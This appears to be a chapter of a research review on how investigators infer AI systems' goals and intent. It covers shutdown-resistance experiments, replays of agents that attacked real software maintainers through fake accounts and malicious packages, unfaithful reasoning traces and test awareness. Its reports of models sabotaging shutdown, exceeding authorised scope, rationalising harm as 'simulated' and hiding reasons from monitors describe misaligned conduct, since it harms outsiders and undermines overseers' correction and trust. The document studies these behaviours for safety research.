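A system can pursue a goal wholeheartedly and still fail because it lacks the ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate effort from ability by comparing a model's results with what it could have achieved by using all its relevant abilities:

**GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)**

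If random choices produce a 15 cm tower, a model that can build an 18 cm tower but builds a 17 cm one scores 2/3, because it achieves 2 cm of the possible 3 cm improvement. A less skilled model can still score 1 if it builds the tallest tower it can.

The researchers used a simulated world of toy blocks. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each measurement of a block's height was imprecise, so the model needed to measure several times. The researchers first had the model only estimate one block's height and recorded its errors. They then simulated how well it would build if it measured just as carefully during the larger task. Other tasks involved planning two towers of similar height and building them despite random disruptions and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia.

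Most of the eight models tested from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025 did not fully use their abilities. All eight took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and noted that it should probably measure again, but went ahead with a poor tower. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

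The models ranked in roughly the same order across the tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable property of each model. But the experiment measured only how hard models pursued the goal in their instructions. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that training may also have taught the models to finish quickly or keep their answers short. A low score is therefore not reassuring, because it could reflect a competing goal.

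The results are also too old to show how hard current agents try. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, persisted through about 1,800 failed actions in its hacking exercise. Even so, *Push Your Agent* (2026) tested whether agents keep working until they have completed a specified number of items, and found that even stronger frontier agents still had difficulty when the number was high. An agent may stop early because it has lost count, so stopping early does not prove that it lacked the goal.

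*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines both the behaviour and the internal representations of GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, as it moves through small mazes drawn in text. Rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference to the model's performance, so it was not relying on a particular layout.

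When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key in every run. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. The key was therefore mostly a means to an end, as the counterfactual definition would predict. But 75% of the model's wasted moves were towards the useless key. Someone who saw only those moves could easily conclude that the model wanted keys, when it may have learned that keys are usually useful in mazes.

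The researchers also trained probes, which are small programs for decoding information from a model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the maze, including the positions of the model and the goal, as well as plans several moves long. The model's actions were broadly consistent with this map and these plans. Probes can help explain a bad move, because behaviour alone cannot show whether it came from a wrong belief about where the goal is. But a probe can decode information that the model does not use, and a map of a small maze is much easier to recognise than a plan to deceive someone.

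### A model playing a character

A more basic objection is that a language model has no goals and only plays characters that do. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) describes the model as a simulator that can produce many characters. On this view, it is a mistake to attribute a character's apparent beliefs and goals to the dialogue system itself, because it is "role-play all the way down". An agent that deletes a log to hide an error might then be playing a guilty employee.

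Much of the reply comes from the same work, which argues that once role-play affects the world through tools such as email, the difference between pretending to act for oneself and really doing so starts to look "a little moot". The log is deleted either way, and the prediction may be the same too, since an agent consistently playing an employee who hides mistakes will stop deleting logs when the mistakes are already hidden. Such an agent would pass the counterfactual test, and Dennett's approach would justify attributing the goal of hiding mistakes to it without settling what underlies the role-play.

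The law also sometimes attributes intent to entities that are not human. Ashton cites the criminal liability of companies as an example, but concedes that companies are made up of people with their own intentions. A language model contains no such people, so the comparison supports using the word "intent" for practical purposes more than it supports blaming the model.

The objection still matters for predicting when the behaviour will stop. If a model broke into a system because it was playing a hacker, it should behave better when nothing in its task suggests that role. An investigator can test this by changing the role while keeping the agent's opportunities and incentives the same. Claude Mythos 5 also tried to cross its limits in Anthropic's simulated software and data engineering tasks, so any role it was playing was not confined to hacking exercises.

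## Re-running AI behaviour to separate a goal from other causes

Investigators can give a model a different role and run it again, which courts cannot do with the conduct they judge. The judges in the Myanmar case had to decide whether soldiers shot at fleeing Rohingya to kill them or to keep them moving, and nobody could repeat the operation with one order changed.

A replay experiment runs a model again in a reconstructed situation, often with one feature changed. This works because a trained model's parameters stay the same between runs, and nothing carries over from an earlier run unless someone includes it in the new transcript. But a model's output is partly random, so the same starting point can lead to different actions, and a single replay is weak evidence. Investigators need to run each version many times and compare how often the behaviour occurs with and without the change.

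### Designing a replay

The investigator first lists the possible explanations for the behaviour, then looks for a change that should affect the behaviour if one explanation is true but not if another is.

The second step is easy to get wrong. Fortune (2026) reported on University of California research in which AI models acted to protect other models from shutdown. The models might have been copying human loyalty from their training text, or might have had a general aversion to harming other agents. They did it more when they knew that other models existed in the scenario, but both explanations predict that. Testing whether a model protects one that had sabotaged it would distinguish them better, because people are less loyal to their enemies.

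The number of runs also matters. A model that misbehaves about 11% of the time would still behave well in all of 25 runs about one time in twenty, so a model with 25 clean runs could still have a misbehaviour rate that high. After 1,000 clean runs, the corresponding rate is about 0.3%.

### The dispute over shutdown

In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety non-profit, reported that some models interfered with a mechanism for shutting them down. The models were partway through a series of maths problems when they learned that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 often sabotaged the mechanism, sometimes even after being told to comply. One possible explanation was that the models wanted to survive.

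Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested that explanation in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), using a similar set-up and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model had to collect maths problems one at a time and submit all the answers at the end, so a shutdown in the middle would stop it from finishing. It complied immediately in 7% of 1,000 runs. Adding an instruction that a shutdown message might come and that the model must comply raised the rate to 84%.

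Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, including looking at a file or trying to save answers first, so the 93% and 16% figures are not rates of sabotage. Palisade counted only successful sabotage. Still, some of the failures in the warned version were serious, such as attempts to rename the shutdown file or make it impossible to run.

In the warned version, whenever the model failed to comply, its reasoning trace mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress. The researchers then made three changes whose effects should differ depending on whether the model was trying to survive, was determined to finish, or did not know which instruction mattered more. The table shows the results expected under each explanation and the actual results from 1,000 runs of each version.

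| Explanation | Told that shutdown takes priority | Also told it will be wiped and replaced | Shut down only after finishing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A survival drive stronger than its instructions | Resists | Resists, perhaps more often | Resists |
| A drive to finish that is stronger than its instructions | Resists | Resists | Complies |
| Doubt about which instruction comes first | Complies | Complies | Complies |
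| Result | 100% complied | 100% complied | 100% complied |

The results are good evidence against a strong survival drive in this setting. They are much weaker evidence against a mild preference for survival that gives way to clear instructions, because a model with that preference would also be expected to comply in all three versions. The threat to wipe the model had no visible effect, but the researchers added it to instructions that already produced perfect compliance. Adding it to the version with 84% compliance would be a more sensitive test, since a mild preference could then lower that rate.

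Palisade's researchers replied that they had never attributed the behaviour to a survival drive and also thought the models were mainly trying to complete their task. The two groups disagreed more about whether clear instructions solve the problem. Palisade's clearest instruction was that allowing shutdown should take priority over "literally any other instruction". This seems unambiguous, yet OpenAI's models often still disabled the shutdown script.

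Google DeepMind's own wording eliminated resistance to shutdown in o3 and o4-mini, another OpenAI model, over 500 runs. Palisade's wording worked less well in the same set-up. Google DeepMind's researchers took this as more evidence that models are very sensitive to how people instruct them. That is true, but if two instructions clearly give shutdown priority and only one works, the model is responding to something besides their meaning.

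Palisade's later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted the shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task. The strength, clarity and position of the instruction to allow shutdown affected the results. Models were consistently less likely to obey it in the system prompt, which contains a developer's standing instructions, than in the user's message. Ambiguity about priorities does not explain this well, because the system prompt is supposed to carry more authority.

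In a different objection, a critic of the Google DeepMind study argued that a model may work out that shutdown would stop it from achieving its goal, and act on that reasoning unless an explicit instruction outweighs it. Clear instructions would then prevent the behaviour without removing the reasoning that caused it. The critic expected this reasoning to become stronger as developers train models on longer tasks, and doubted that developers could forbid every harmful shortcut in advance.

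Another commenter replied that the results could be explained by a model just trying to finish its assigned task. This explanation is simpler, but it does not remove the critic's worry. Under the counterfactual definition of intent, a model that blocks its shutdown to finish some maths intends to stay running as a means to that end. It would have the same reason to stay running in any task that a shutdown would interrupt.

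### Replaying the UK incident

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag exercise with internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

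Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated part of the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this mistake explained the attack. When a transcript becomes too long, the model writes a summary of its work and continues from that. The researchers edited a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, so that the model resumed the task with different information.

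They first replaced words such as "personas", which wrongly implied that real people were characters. They then added up to 16 clarifications, including that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise and connected to the task only by a coincidence of names, that the maintainer was not an authorised target, and that the attack would affect real people and would not lead to the flag. A simulator without internet access produced the responses to the model's commands, so nothing the model did could reach a real person.

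The researchers ran 25 replays at each of nine levels of clarification, from none to all 16, and counted Mythos 5 as continuing the attack if it prepared or attempted a harmful action. The attack rate did not fall as they added clarifications, and with all 16 the model continued in every run. When they also added a section telling it not to attack and to undo what it had already done, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

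If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it mistook the maintainer for part of the exercise, the clarifications should have reduced the rate of attacks. They did change its answers to direct questions. With about four clarifications, it said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope.

The researchers also asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after each step of the replays that had all 16 clarifications. As the attack went on, it increasingly said that the maintainer was simulated. Another model, Claude Opus 5, reviewed what Mythos 5 had observed in those 25 runs and judged that the observations counted against a connection between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs, in favour of one in a single run, and neither way in six. An honest mistake should become less likely as contrary evidence accumulates, but this one became more likely. This supports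 the explanation that Järviniemi and colleagues call "motivated reasoning", which resembles the biased reasoning Anthropic found in its own incidents.

Unclear scope also explains little of the behaviour, since one clarification stated that the maintainer was not an authorised target. An explicit prohibition worked much better, as did a notice about permission in Anthropic's replay of the Claude Opus 4.7 incident. But people rarely think to forbid an agent from attacking strangers, so a model that needs such a prohibition is still dangerous.

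It is less clear that Mythos 5 was pursuing the flag. According to one of the clarifications, the attack would not lead to the flag, and an agent that believed this and wanted only the flag would have tried something else. Mythos 5 may not have believed it, since it increasingly said that attacking the maintainer would help with the task. A replay that also offered a permitted route to the flag would better test whether Mythos 5 attacked to get the flag.

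The model may also have been following its own notes. The edited summary still contained a ranked list of next steps, with the attack on the maintainer near the top. A model that was only working through the list would ignore new facts about the maintainer but might obey a direct order to stop, which is roughly what Mythos 5 did.

In other scenarios, UK AISI has tested whether models continue unfinished sabotage attempts. Claude Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time, compared with 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0% for Opus 4.7. So models do not usually continue a misdeed just because it is unfinished, although those tests did not include Mythos 5.

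### How much the result should change the odds

A likelihood ratio can compare two explanations for the 25 attacks in a row. One is that Mythos 5 attacked because of an honest mistake, and the other is that it would have attacked whether or not the maintainer was real. To use invented numbers, suppose all 16 clarifications would stop a mistaken model in half of its runs, but an indifferent one in only 5%.

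- Probability of 25 attacks if the model was mistaken: 0.5²⁵ = 0.00000003
- Probability of 25 attacks if it was indifferent: 0.95²⁵ = 0.28
- Likelihood ratio: about 9 million to 1 in favour of indifference

Nobody should believe that ratio. All 25 runs used the same edited summary and the same simulator, and a flaw in either could make a model attack every time, whatever its reasons. If there is a 5% chance of such a flaw, the probability of 25 attacks is at least 0.05 even for a mistaken model, and the ratio becomes:

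**(0.95 × 0.28 + 0.05) / 0.05 ≈ 6**

Running the same replay 25 times gives useful evidence, but far less than 25 independent observations would. Counting the runs as independent is the same mistake as treating ten burned villages as ten separate facts. Investigators can learn more by reconstructing the situation in a different way than by running the same replay again.

### Different scenarios and newer models

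Järviniemi and colleagues used 100 simulated hacking exercises to separate a goal from other causes of a model's behaviour. Each began with a summary of failed attempts and an authorised target, and the researchers counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. They also looked at the reasons in the models' traces for not going through with an attack.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Runs | Main reason given for not attacking |
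| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | 500 | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 300 | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | 200 | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 500 | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | 500 | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 300 | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 300 | Out of scope or harmful |
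| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 500 | Practical barriers |

The result for Mythos 5 makes it hard to attribute the original incident to one unfortunate set of notes. The last two rows show why rates need explanation. GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, but mostly because it met obstacles or expected to, so it might behave worse where attacking is easier. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, since 153 of its 200 runs reached the transcript length limit before they were due to end.

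Some models did much worse in the replay of the incident than in the scenarios. Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.5 often continued the attack while saying, when asked, that it would harm a real person. Some of the difference arises because the replay counted preparations, while the scenarios counted only attempted delivery. But the replay also started with an attack under way, and it seems harder for these models to abandon an attack than to avoid starting one.

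Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack in either experiment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models behaved better. Training may have improved them, or they may be better at recognising a test. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 considered the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while newer Claude models did so much more often. This evidence doesn't show how much of the improvement would carry over to ordinary use.

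### Lessons from research on apes

Summerfield and colleagues compared studies of AI scheming to ape-language research and criticised them for relying on anecdotes, lacking proper controls and using mentalistic language (words such as "wants" or "deceives" that attribute a mind to the system).

The ape studies show why these problems matter. Washoe, a chimpanzee who had learned some American Sign Language, made the signs for "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan. She may have invented a name for the swan, or she may have signed about the water and then the bird. Herbert Terrace, who led the project to teach the chimpanzee Nim to sign, first thought Nim was making sentences. He changed his mind after videotapes showed that Nim was often copying signs his teacher had just made.

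The shutdown and AISI studies largely avoid the first problem. They report rates from hundreds or thousands of runs, and AISI's 100 scenarios cover much more than the incident that prompted them. AISI's report also quotes striking passages from reasoning traces, but it says the researchers picked them for clarity, so they don't show how often such reasoning occurs.

Google DeepMind's study has better controls than the AISI replay. Its researchers moved the shutdown to the end of the task, which removed the conflict between the two instructions without changing the original wording. The AISI replay would have been better with a version containing 16 irrelevant additions, to show the effect of longer notes alone. The missing control matters little for Mythos 5, whose attack rate did not fall, but it matters for any model that attacked less as the notes grew.

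Mentalistic language is harder to avoid. "Motivated reasoning" suggests a mind that wants something, but Järviniemi and colleagues tied the phrase to counts of how often each model used 15 kinds of bad argument about whether the maintainer was real. Mythos 5 used them most. All the bad arguments they found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas careless reasoning should produce some errors in the other direction.

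Mythos 5's most common bad argument was that the maintainer was an AI agent because a file showed that the maintainer used an AI coding assistant. Many human programmers use such assistants, so the file has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Others may dispute which arguments the researchers counted as bad, but they can check the list because the researchers published it with their reasons.

Both teams also used AI models as judges. Claude Opus 5 classified the AISI results, including its own. In the shutdown study, Gemini 2.5 Pro classified its own reasoning traces, and people checked a sample. A model may overlook the same things as the system it is judging, especially when it judges itself. The main shutdown result avoids this problem because a simple program can check whether the model requested the next task.

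### Ruling out explanations in court and by experiment

Replay experiments rule out explanations by the same reasoning the majority used in the Myanmar case. But judges are limited to the evidence the violence left behind, and they cannot create more evidence when it fits two explanations equally well. An AI investigator in that position can often design a run in which the two explanations predict different behaviour.

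Klamberg warns that a rival explanation need not exclude the alleged intent, and this also applies to AI. Rajamanoharan and Nanda showed that unclear instructions explain most of Gemini's resistance, but the model could also have a slight preference for staying on. They acknowledge this possibility and claim only that their set-up is too noisy to measure such a preference. A court would reject the allegation because of this doubt, but a researcher has reason to build a better test.

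Investigators also have to consider that more than one explanation may be true, as judges do when an army may have wanted both to punish people and to drive them out. Mythos 5, for example, could have misjudged the maintainer at first and later ignored the evidence that it was wrong. Testing each explanation separately might miss this, whereas the AISI team could add facts, scope limits and a prohibition together and see what the model still did.

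The comparison is only as reliable as the reconstruction. The AISI replays used an edited summary instead of the full transcript and a simulator instead of the internet. They also started when the attack was well advanced, so the 25 attacks in 25 runs do not show how likely Mythos 5 was to reach that point. In the original evaluation, 34 of Mythos 5's 43 runs involved no unsanctioned actions.

A model that recognises a test can distort the results in either direction. It may attack because it thinks its surroundings are simulated and nobody would get hurt, or hold back because it thinks researchers are testing its alignment. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of the AISI scenarios that the results of its commands were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate is hard to interpret. The AISI team left the model out of its main analysis of the replayed incident for the same reason. The possibility that the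 shutdown message was part of the real challenge appeared in Gemini's traces in 33% of the runs where it did not comply at once, and in 89% of such runs when it had been warned.

Courts also face the problem that being watched can change behaviour. Bosnian Serb forces, for example, may have killed fewer people in 1992 because journalists were watching. A court that suspects this can examine what the forces did where no journalists were present. Investigators could use transcripts of ordinary use in the same way for an AI model, provided that the transcripts include situations with similar incentives to misbehave.

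Neither judges nor investigators can test an explanation that nobody has thought of. Rajamanoharan and Nanda found a new explanation when they read Gemini's outputs. The model had to issue one more command to comply with the shutdown, but sometimes it issued none because it misinterpreted stopping as the way to accept shutdown. The scoring counted this as a failure to comply, although the model was trying to obey. They gave shutdown priority and added an instruction to keep issuing the command in the same revision, so correcting this misunderstanding may account for some of the rise in compliance from 84% to 100%.

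## What an AI system says as evidence of its aims

Rajamanoharan and Nanda found Gemini's misunderstanding about shutdown by reading what the model had written. An agent's own words can suggest explanations that nobody had thought to test, but investigators have to decide how far to believe them. The words come in three forms:

- A reasoning trace comes before an action, and developers and monitoring programs often read it.
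- A message goes to someone else, such as a user or a stranger. It is meant to have an effect on the reader, like the messages Mythos 5 sent from fake accounts to press a software maintainer in the UK incident.
- An explanation comes afterwards, in reply to a question about what the model did.

Judges weighing a leader's words ask who heard them, what pressure the leader was under, and whether the leader's conduct matched them. By those tests, a model's reasoning trace looks like good evidence, because it resembles the Brioni transcript, in which people who were about to act talked among themselves. An explanation the model gives later is more like a defendant's testimony. It may be even weaker evidence, because the model has only the transcript of what it did and may be inferring its reasons from the same text as the investigator.

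### Anthropic's explanation in July

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) attributes three break-ins largely to the models' false belief that the real systems they reached were part of the exercise. The company considered this belief arguably reasonable because the models' instructions had ruled out internet access.

The main evidence was the models' reasoning traces. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing its malicious package on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then decided the internet was simulated, because it did not recognise the authorities that certified its connections and because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026. Both the authorities and the date were real. When real companies' security scanners installed the package, the model took them for scripted actors.

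The system's conduct should have raised more doubt. It needed an email account to publish the package and a phone number to get the account, so it looked for money to pay for the number. Even in July, Anthropic wrote that a human participant would probably have realised by that point that this was no longer just an exercise.

On 9 September the company withdrew its explanation in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It also added a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into an outsider's machine. This time the researchers tested what the models said they believed.

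### Checking what Mythos 5 said it believed

The researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of commands the model had run during the incident, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. In its trace from the incident, the model had clearly treated new evidence as real after only 1% of actions. It had called the evidence simulated after 72% and had not addressed whether it was real after the other 27%.

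So the model could recognise the evidence. An honest reasoner would show some of this gap too, because the copies had not read the instructions saying there was no internet access. Anyone who starts out confident will explain away a few odd details, but explaining away most of what one sees, for hours, is harder to excuse.

The researchers also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to publishing the package, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might do so. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400. Throughout this period, the model kept encountering evidence that the internet was real.

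When the model admitted some chance of real harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. It withdrew the admission in 56% of these cases and stopped or cut back in only 7%. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When challenged, it called that figure a "lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2%.

As UK AISI did later, the researchers tested whether signs of a real target would weaken the attack. They added such signs to replays of the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan. The share of traces in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in about 45% of replays, the same as before. Then they added a line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet. With that line, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated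 way to upload it.

Like the UK replays, the first result counts against an honest mistake, but a completely indifferent model would have ignored the flat statement as well. Mythos 5 behaved as if it needed only some way to describe its target as simulated, and it stopped when the evidence ruled that out. It is unclear how much evidence is needed to stop it, since 16 clarifications did not do so in the UK replays.

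### The other three models

The table shows what each model said about its target and one of the checks that Anthropic ran.

| Model | What it said | How often | What the check found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Its surroundings were simulated | After 72% of actions | Copies judged 79% of the evidence real |
| Internal research model | It was in a replica of the internet | In 75% of replays | Copies judged 66% of the evidence real, against 31% in its own trace |
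| Claude Opus 4.7 | The company was real, and the attack was authorised | In 89% and 75% of answers | Asked who had authorised it, it always conceded that it had no permission |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Its targets were part of the exercise | In 87% of passages in its trace | Asked directly, it never called them unrelated to the exercise |

The internal research model eventually recognised a real company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped. In July Anthropic treated this as a hopeful sign because the model was its most recent. But when the researchers replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original transcript had made it look more careful than it was.

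In another set of replays, the researchers changed the model's instructions so that it could end a task without penalty if the environment had broken it. In every replay, the model gave up within four turns of finding that its original target was gone. In the real incident, the early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to abandon its task eight times, but the command did not work. Both models seem to have persisted in good part because they had no way to quit.

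The internal model also conceded, in every answer, that its reasoning had been at least partly biased. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the question already included the claim that the model was explaining away the signs of a real internet, and models tend to agree with users. A lawyer would object to the question as leading. The same caution applies to Opus 4.7, which gave up its claim to be authorised only when the researchers pressed it to name a specific grant of permission.

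Opus 4.7's behaviour better supports its original claim, since a notice about permission held it back and evidence that the company was real did not. The model was still careless, because in replays of key moments its trace showed it questioning who owned the system or whether it had permission only 1.5% of the time.

### Why Anthropic found no concealment

The models hid little of what they did. Mythos 5 wrote out its plan to publish a malicious package before carrying it out, and Opus 4.7 described the people in the database as "real app users". Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence of the attacks or to evade oversight. It also found no sign in Mythos 5's reasoning that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading.

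The reburials at Srebrenica suggested that the perpetrators knew they had committed crimes, and these transcripts contain no comparable evidence of concealment. But an agent that sincerely believes it is in an exercise has no reason to hide anything, and neither does one too absorbed in its task to care. The model's openness is therefore evidence mainly against its having a secret plan of its own.

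The finding of no concealment is weaker for Mythos 5's doubts than for its actions. Some of its answers contradicted each other, so they cannot all have been honest reports of a belief. It also acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when the researchers described the question as a private note that operators would not read, and in 13% otherwise. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model suppresses such concerns when it writes to people. That may be right, but the effect is modest, and the researchers found that other changes of wording also altered the answers.

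### Whether traces show what drives an answer

An investigator rarely knows the true cause of a model's behaviour, so researchers have built tests in which they supply the cause themselves. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes the best-known one, from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025). Chen and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed the answer. In these cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its reasoning trace 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. In another experiment, models that had learned in training to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so in less than 2% of cases.

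Young ran a similar test on 12 models whose parameters are public. The rate at which they acknowledged hints ranged from about 40% to 90%, so there is no single figure for how far to trust a trace. The rate also depended on the type of hint, and was only 54% for hints that appealed to a user's opinion. Three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases also gave rates up to 13 percentage points apart.

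A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. Young concludes that the models recognise a hint's influence but suppress it when answering the user. The omission may be more innocent, since nobody had asked the models what influenced them and final answers are usually short. Either way, someone who read only the final answers would miss most of the influence.

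Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested the explanations that models give after answering. They asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, which almost always included Einstein. They then inserted a thought into the reasoning trace saying that the model must avoid Einstein because he was human and the model hated humans. Across 50 such questions, the expected name then appeared in only 8% to 26% of answers, depending on the model.

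When the researchers asked why the name was missing, the models gave the planted reason in only 1% to 18% of replies. More often, they invented a respectable reason, such as wanting to cover different fields. When the planted reason was milder, they disclosed it in 14% to 71% of replies. The test was strict, because a reply counted only if the model restated the reason as its own. The models also hadn't written the planted reason themselves. Still, the experiment shows that text in a trace can drive an answer and that a model's later account can leave it out.

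Reasoning traces are probably most reliable when the model needs them to complete the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites earlier studies that reached this conclusion. On easier tasks, a trace can be partly for show. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) found that nine models often kept reasoning in writing after they had internally settled on an answer. Training allows this because, as *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) explains, it rewards traces that lead to correct answers, whether or not the reasoning is valid.

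Mythos 5 could hardly have carried out a plan over almost 1,900 actions without writing the steps down, so its trace is good evidence of the plan. But it could have registered an email account or written a malicious package without claiming that the internet was simulated. That claim only made the plan acceptable, and a model can add a justification after deciding what to do.

### Google's training accident

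Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argued that developers should read models' reasoning traces for signs of an intent to misbehave, but warned that this opportunity may be fragile. Google later discovered by accident one way that training can damage it. In October 2026 Dragan and Popa, in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described a training run in which a penalty for getting credit for a task without doing it as intended, for example by writing code that passes the tests but does not solve the problem, had also applied to the model's written reasoning.

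According to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the traces, while features of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

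Suppose that a model never writes about shortcuts when it takes none. At the start of training, a trace that mentioned no shortcut was about nine times as probable if the model had taken none as if it had taken one (1 / 0.112). By the end, it was less than three times as probable (1 / 0.364). Given these likelihood ratios, such a trace should have reassured an investigator much less at the end of training than at the start.

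This was a small run, separate from any released model, and Google gives it as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. But avoiding such penalties may not be enough. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, can increase the model's control over what its trace contains. Training on text written by other models can also do this. Developers may also fail to notice this control. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro had an unusually high degree of it, but nobody knew this when the model was released because the test for it did not yet exist.

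### When a model suspects a test

OpenAI says its newer models can often detect tests, as AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports. A model that detects a test may give the answers it predicts evaluators want or, as with the replays, do more harm because it sees no real victims.

Anthropic saw the second effect when it rebuilt parts of the incidents as a simulated hacking exercise. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model's trace described something as fake. Mythos 5 usually treated the whole environment as simulated, but in 24% of its harmful runs it treated the systems as real and the people as bots or actors.

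That pattern has two possible causes. Models may do harm because they believe nobody will suffer, or they may say nobody will suffer because they have already decided on the harmful action. This exercise is also harder to interpret because the models were right that nobody would suffer.

An experiment with the internal research model shows that what a model writes in its reasoning can influence what it does next. The researchers replayed the moment when the model had recognised a real company, and wrote the opening of its next thought for it. The model backed off in every replay when they wrote that the target was real, in 14% when they wrote a neutral opening, and in none when they wrote that the internet was simulated. So a statement that everything is simulated can help cause an attack even if the model first wrote it as an excuse.

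Training may have made that excuse familiar. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 called reckless or dishonest behaviour acceptable because the setting was simulated. In one, it paid for a ticket with a colleague's credit card and justified this by saying it was in a sandbox. The setting was in fact simulated each time. The behaviour became rarer as training went on, so Anthropic doubts that training consistently encouraged it.

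Models often act on hints without acknowledging them, so a model may suspect a test even if it never mentions one in its trace. UK AISI's figure of 2% for how often Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test is therefore a minimum.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability, the study of a model's internal activity, can in principle reveal a doubt that the model never wrote down. Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder, which turns a moment of internal activity into a paragraph of English. It also used the template lens, which measures how closely that activity resembles the activity that usually comes before a particular word, such as "perhaps".

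For 44 of the 234 actions in which Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated, the autoencoder's description suggested that something was real. At one point the model wrote that it was at a simulated payment page, while the autoencoder described a real one as having loaded. The mismatch could reflect an unspoken belief that the page was real, or it could reflect how realistic the page looked, which a model might register while still thinking it was a copy. To tell which, researchers would need to know how often the autoencoder produces such descriptions when a model sincerely believes it is in a simulation.

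The template lens detected signs of words such as "probably" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar text. That is about 1.4 times as often, which is a small difference even if the tool works perfectly.

The autoencoder also produced phrases such as "building a justification for continuing" for 4% of the answers in which Mythos 5 said that its actions were harmless. Anthropic notes that the model was writing such an argument, so the tool may only have been describing the text. For the internal research model, researchers found a stable signal of this kind in 10 of 210 answers where it said it would never attack a real target and then carried on, but no reliable signal in answers where it stopped. If the model stopped in only the 15 remaining answers to the same question, a tool that detects the signal in 5% of answers would find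 none in that group about half the time.

Hao and colleagues report that patterns associated with deception and flattery were strongly active when models invented reasons for leaving out the expected name. This is suggestive, but a pattern that researchers label "deception" may respond to text that merely sounds like an excuse.

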